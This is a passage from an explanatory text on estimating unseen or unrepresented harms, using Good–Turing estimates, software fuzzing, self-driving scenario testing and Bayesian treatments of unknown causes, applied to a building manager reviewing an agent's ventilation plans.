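The manager can estimate most of these numbers from records. Suppose the building's log contains 60 harms from 1,200 plans, which gives the 5%. Twenty of those harms are of kinds the simulator does not represent, such as stuffiness and noise. But a new plan may also cause a kind of harm that has never happened in the building and so is not in the log.

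The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next harm will be of a kind not yet in the log. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log by the total number of harms logged. If six kinds appear once among the 60 harms, the estimated chance is 6/60, or 10%.

We can see why this works by removing each of the 60 harms from the log in turn and checking whether the other 59 include another of its kind. For six harms they don't, because their kinds appear only once, so each of those six would have surprised someone who had seen only the others.

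A kind of harm that makes up a share s of all harms appears exactly once among n harms with probability n·s·(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves s·(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the kind is absent from the first n − 1 harms and appears in the next. Summing over all kinds gives the chance that the next harm after n − 1 is of a kind not seen before, which is nearly the same as the chance after n. As *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) points out, the estimate needs no assumption about how common the different kinds are.

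About 10% of future harms will be of new kinds, and the manager cautiously assumes that the simulator represents none of them. The simulator fails to represent a third of the harms in the log, and the same should be true of the remaining 90% of future harms, so another 30% of the total is unrepresented. Unrepresented harm is therefore 40% of all harm, or 2 of the 5 percentage points.

The 10% is uncertain, since chance could easily have produced three or nine kinds that appear once instead of six, which would have made the estimate 5% or 15%. It also covers all the new kinds together, and a manager may be more worried about one in particular, such as a disabled fire alarm. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that existing results on unseen events apply only to their total, and discusses limits for individual ones. If a particular event has not occurred in n cases, its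 probability is below −ln(0.05)/n with 95% confidence. For 60 harms that limit is 5%, so a disabled fire alarm could cause almost one harm in 20 without having appeared in the log.

### Software testing and self-driving cars

Good–Turing estimates suit software testing particularly well. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Böhme with observing that this resembles an ecologist's search for new species, if each branch of the program that an input reaches counts as a species. A Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input reaches something new, and *STADS* (2018) proposes using it to assess the risk that remains when testing stops. If the fuzzer has found no errors, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because the first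 error would be a new discovery. For example, if a fuzzer has run 100,000 inputs without an error and only one input has reached each of 20 branches, the limit is about 0.02%.

The conditions here are unusually good because the fuzzer generates inputs randomly, can run millions of them, and records every new branch. Even so, the limit applies to inputs from the fuzzer, not to those an attacker might choose.

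Makers of self-driving cars similarly have to account for traffic situations they don't know about. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains, the safety standard ISO 21448 has them evaluate the risk from known situations explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use a related calculation, the coupon collector's problem of how many packets someone must buy to get every picture in a set. Good–Turing estimates the share of unseen kinds from the data, whereas Hauer and colleagues choose a share and calculate how much data it would take to find a kind that common. In their invented highway data, which contain 15 types of traffic situation, a type that makes up 0.1% of situations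 has a 95% chance of turning up within about 3,000 recorded samples. For 0.01% it takes about 30,000 samples, and for 0.001% about 330,000. If engineers have recorded more samples than their chosen share requires without meeting a new type, they can stop collecting.

According to Hauer and colleagues, this requires independent samples, a constant probability for each type, and data that cover the variety of places where the car will drive, not just one straight 10 km stretch of highway. Similarly, an agent's record in one office building is weak evidence of how it will perform in a hospital.

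In one reported case, a data set's compilers had sorted the recordings into six types of their own, which prevented the discovery of new ones. A complaint form with five tick boxes has the same effect. Every complaint goes into an existing box, so after a few months no box holds exactly one complaint, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next complaint is a new kind drops to zero.

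*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on a self-driving safety blog, recommends the simpler measure of how often something turns up that the designers had not thought of. If testing turns up a surprise every hour, surprises will probably continue at that rate after release. The post stresses that this works only if people look for surprises, and that they should investigate near misses and odd behaviour that did no damage.

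### Rare, severe and unnoticed harms

The Good–Turing estimate is least useful for the harms that worry reviewers most. Suppose one plan in 10,000 causes a harm a thousand times as damaging as an ordinary complaint. A log of 1,200 plans has an 89% chance of containing no example of it. This harm would make up 0.2% of all harms but about two-thirds of the total damage. Good–Turing counts every harm equally, so reviewers can infer little about the expected damage from a low estimate.

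*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines a version of its measure that multiplies the probability of each poorly covered situation by a weight for its consequences. This helps with situations that have occurred at least once, but nobody knows the weights for those that have not.

Pal and colleagues also show that measured coverage depends heavily on what counts as one kind. Merging kinds can only make each look better covered, so a coarse list understates what is missing. In a data set of people's movements, they split 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement, which gave 78 kinds and left more of the data in poorly covered ones. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. They present their measure as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated these results from observed frequencies,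 which give a kind that has never appeared a probability of zero.

The building's earlier log of 40 complaints is an example of a coarse list. Its five kinds of complaint appeared 18, 12, 5, 3 and 2 times. No kind appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. But if one of the two complaints from the neighbours was about a cold wall and the other about noise, counting them separately gives two kinds that appear once and an estimate of 5%.

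Like an incident replay, the estimate depends on what people noticed and reported, so it predicts only the next recorded harm. It also fails when the agent gains a new control or begins to search harder, because its future plans will no longer resemble its past ones. Even with perfect records, a very long list of rare hazards may be too expensive to explore. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that it may be economically infeasible to find enough of the unknown hazards to be confident that a car is safe, even if all the evidence on known hazards is favourable.

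### What a reviewer can do about a known blind spot

The manager often knows what the simulator leaves out. The NRC's draft guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments distinguishes phenomena that nobody has recognised from factors that people have identified but have no agreed method for including. It also covers bounding analyses, which calculate a worst case, for contributors that an assessment omits.

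A separate check of this kind often takes little effort. The manager can refuse Plan B based only on its 4 L/s per person. If stale air accounts for half of the unrepresented harm and the check catches 90% of it, the chance of harm after a clean preview falls from 2.4% to 1.5%. Adding carbon dioxide to the simulator would reduce it by the same amount.

Where no check exists, the manager can approve less than the agent asked for, such as the thermostat change without the slower fan, or one room out of 200. Clean previews of 200 similar rooms are hardly better evidence than a clean preview of one, because the simulator has the same blind spot in every room. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) make such restrictions their first recommendation for automated driving. They argue that avoiding an uncertainty, for example by limiting where the car may drive, removes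 the need for further measures against it.

Gansch and Adee doubt that backup systems can do much about aspects of the world missing from the engineers' models, since engineers can build in only what they know. They consider observation during use more suitable, which is a reason to prefer plans that the manager can undo. If the agent slows the fan in a 200 m³ room and then restores it to 200 L/s, the carbon dioxide level closes nearly two-thirds of the remaining gap to its old value every 17 minutes. Removing the ventilation duct would take much longer to reverse. But someone has to notice the stale air before anyone can restore the fan, and restoring it does not cure a person infected in the meantime.

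A safety margin helps if it applies to a variable that controls the harm the simulation omits. To keep 20 people below 1,000 ppm, the fan has to deliver 172 L/s. If people might breathe out 20% more carbon dioxide than the usual figure, the manager should require 207 L/s. A margin on the indoor temperature would not reduce carbon dioxide, and could again lead the agent to choose a slower fan.

It makes sense to refuse a plan when the expected loss is larger than the benefit. Suppose a plan would save £600, and a harmful plan costs £30,000 on average. With a 2.4% chance of harm, the expected loss is £720, so the manager should refuse. If a separate £100 check lowers the chance to 1.5%, the expected loss falls to £450, and the plan is worth approving even after paying for the check. This arithmetic is a poor guide when nobody could repair or pay for the harm, and the manager may then reasonably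 refuse at a much lower chance.

The manager can also set aside the preview instead of the plan. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe advising a group of humanitarian charities on when to act on weather forecasts. When a forecast contains no useful information, they recommend basing the decision on other factors, and they reject using a misleading forecast merely because it is the best available. Their forecasting systems show a "purple light" when the model's output is abnormal and people should not interpret it in the usual way.

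### Putting a number on harms that nobody has listed

The 2% for unrepresented harm includes an allowance for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, and people disagree about whether such a number can mean anything.

Thompson and Smith use "model-land" for the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions hold exactly. They call an event a Big Surprise if it matters and arises from something the model cannot simulate. In their view, such an event invalidates the model's probabilities rather than updating them, because the conditions behind those probabilities no longer hold. They write that "a model is always blind to things it does not contain", and cite the economic models that many central banks used, which had no financial sector and so may have ruled out a banking collapse like that of 2007–08. Running such a model more times could not have produced a probability for the collapse.

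Thompson and Smith still want decision-makers to have a number for the Big Surprise, as long as it comes from outside the model. When hundreds of a model's forecasts can be compared with outcomes, as with the weather, people can measure how often it fails. Otherwise the number has to come from expert judgement. Their example is an estimate in the IPCC's 2013 report of global temperature in 2100, which nobody will be able to check for decades. The report's experts gave only about a two-thirds chance that the temperature would fall within the range covering the middle 90% of the climate models' results, which moved more than 20 percentage points of probability outside that range.

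A year earlier, Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, had taken the opposite approach and put the unknown inside the risk model. Engineers estimate a system's chance of failure by combining the chances of all the causes they know. Everett and Dezfuli add one more branch for unknown causes and calculate its probability as

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

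where P_K is the probability of failure from known causes and P_T is the total probability of failure. With the meeting room's figures, P_T is 5% and P_K is 3%, which gives 2.1%. This is the same as the chance of harm after a clean preview from a perfect simulator, and for the same reason.

The total, P_T, comes from experience with similar systems. Rockets, for example, have never become much more reliable than one failure in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli would not believe an analysis that predicts one failure in 10,000 for a new design. They anticipate the objection that nobody could have a view about the total, and argue that someone without one would have no grounds to suspect unknown causes. They also estimate what fraction of the total an analysis usually finds, with a range of uncertainty, and use Bayes' theorem to combine this estimate with the results of the analysis. Later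 successes then lower the estimate for unknown causes, a change that a conventional analysis would not reflect.

That fraction is the weak point. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, looked for it in past programmes. They estimate that just before the flight that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found. Nuclear reactors had three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the rate an influential study predicted in 1975. For a new system, they suggest adding a margin of between one and nine times the known risk, depending on factors such as time pressure and new technology. They suggest no margin for a system with at least 125 uses whose failure rate has levelled off.

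These ratios come from hindsight, and they include dangers that engineers knew about but underestimated. If the manager applied them anyway to the 3% chance of represented harm, the chance of unrepresented harm would be between 3% and 27%, and the chance of harm after a clean preview would be between 3.4% and 28%. That range is too wide to decide most plans. But leaving unrepresented harm out of the calculation would make the chance of harm after a clean preview appear to be 0.3%. It would also set unrepresented harm at zero, which both sides of the dispute regard as the wrong default.

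For routine plans, the manager can estimate the chance of harm by counting how many clean previews ended in harm. For a plan unlike any before it, the manager needs to know only whether that chance is above or below the point at which the decision changes. A plan that would save £600, with an average loss of £30,000 if it does harm, is worth approving if the chance of harm is below 2%. The represented harms that the simulator misses account for 0.3 percentage points of this, so the manager has to judge only whether the chance of unrepresented harm is above or below about 1.6%. If nobody can say, the manager can ask for a separate check or try the plan in one room.
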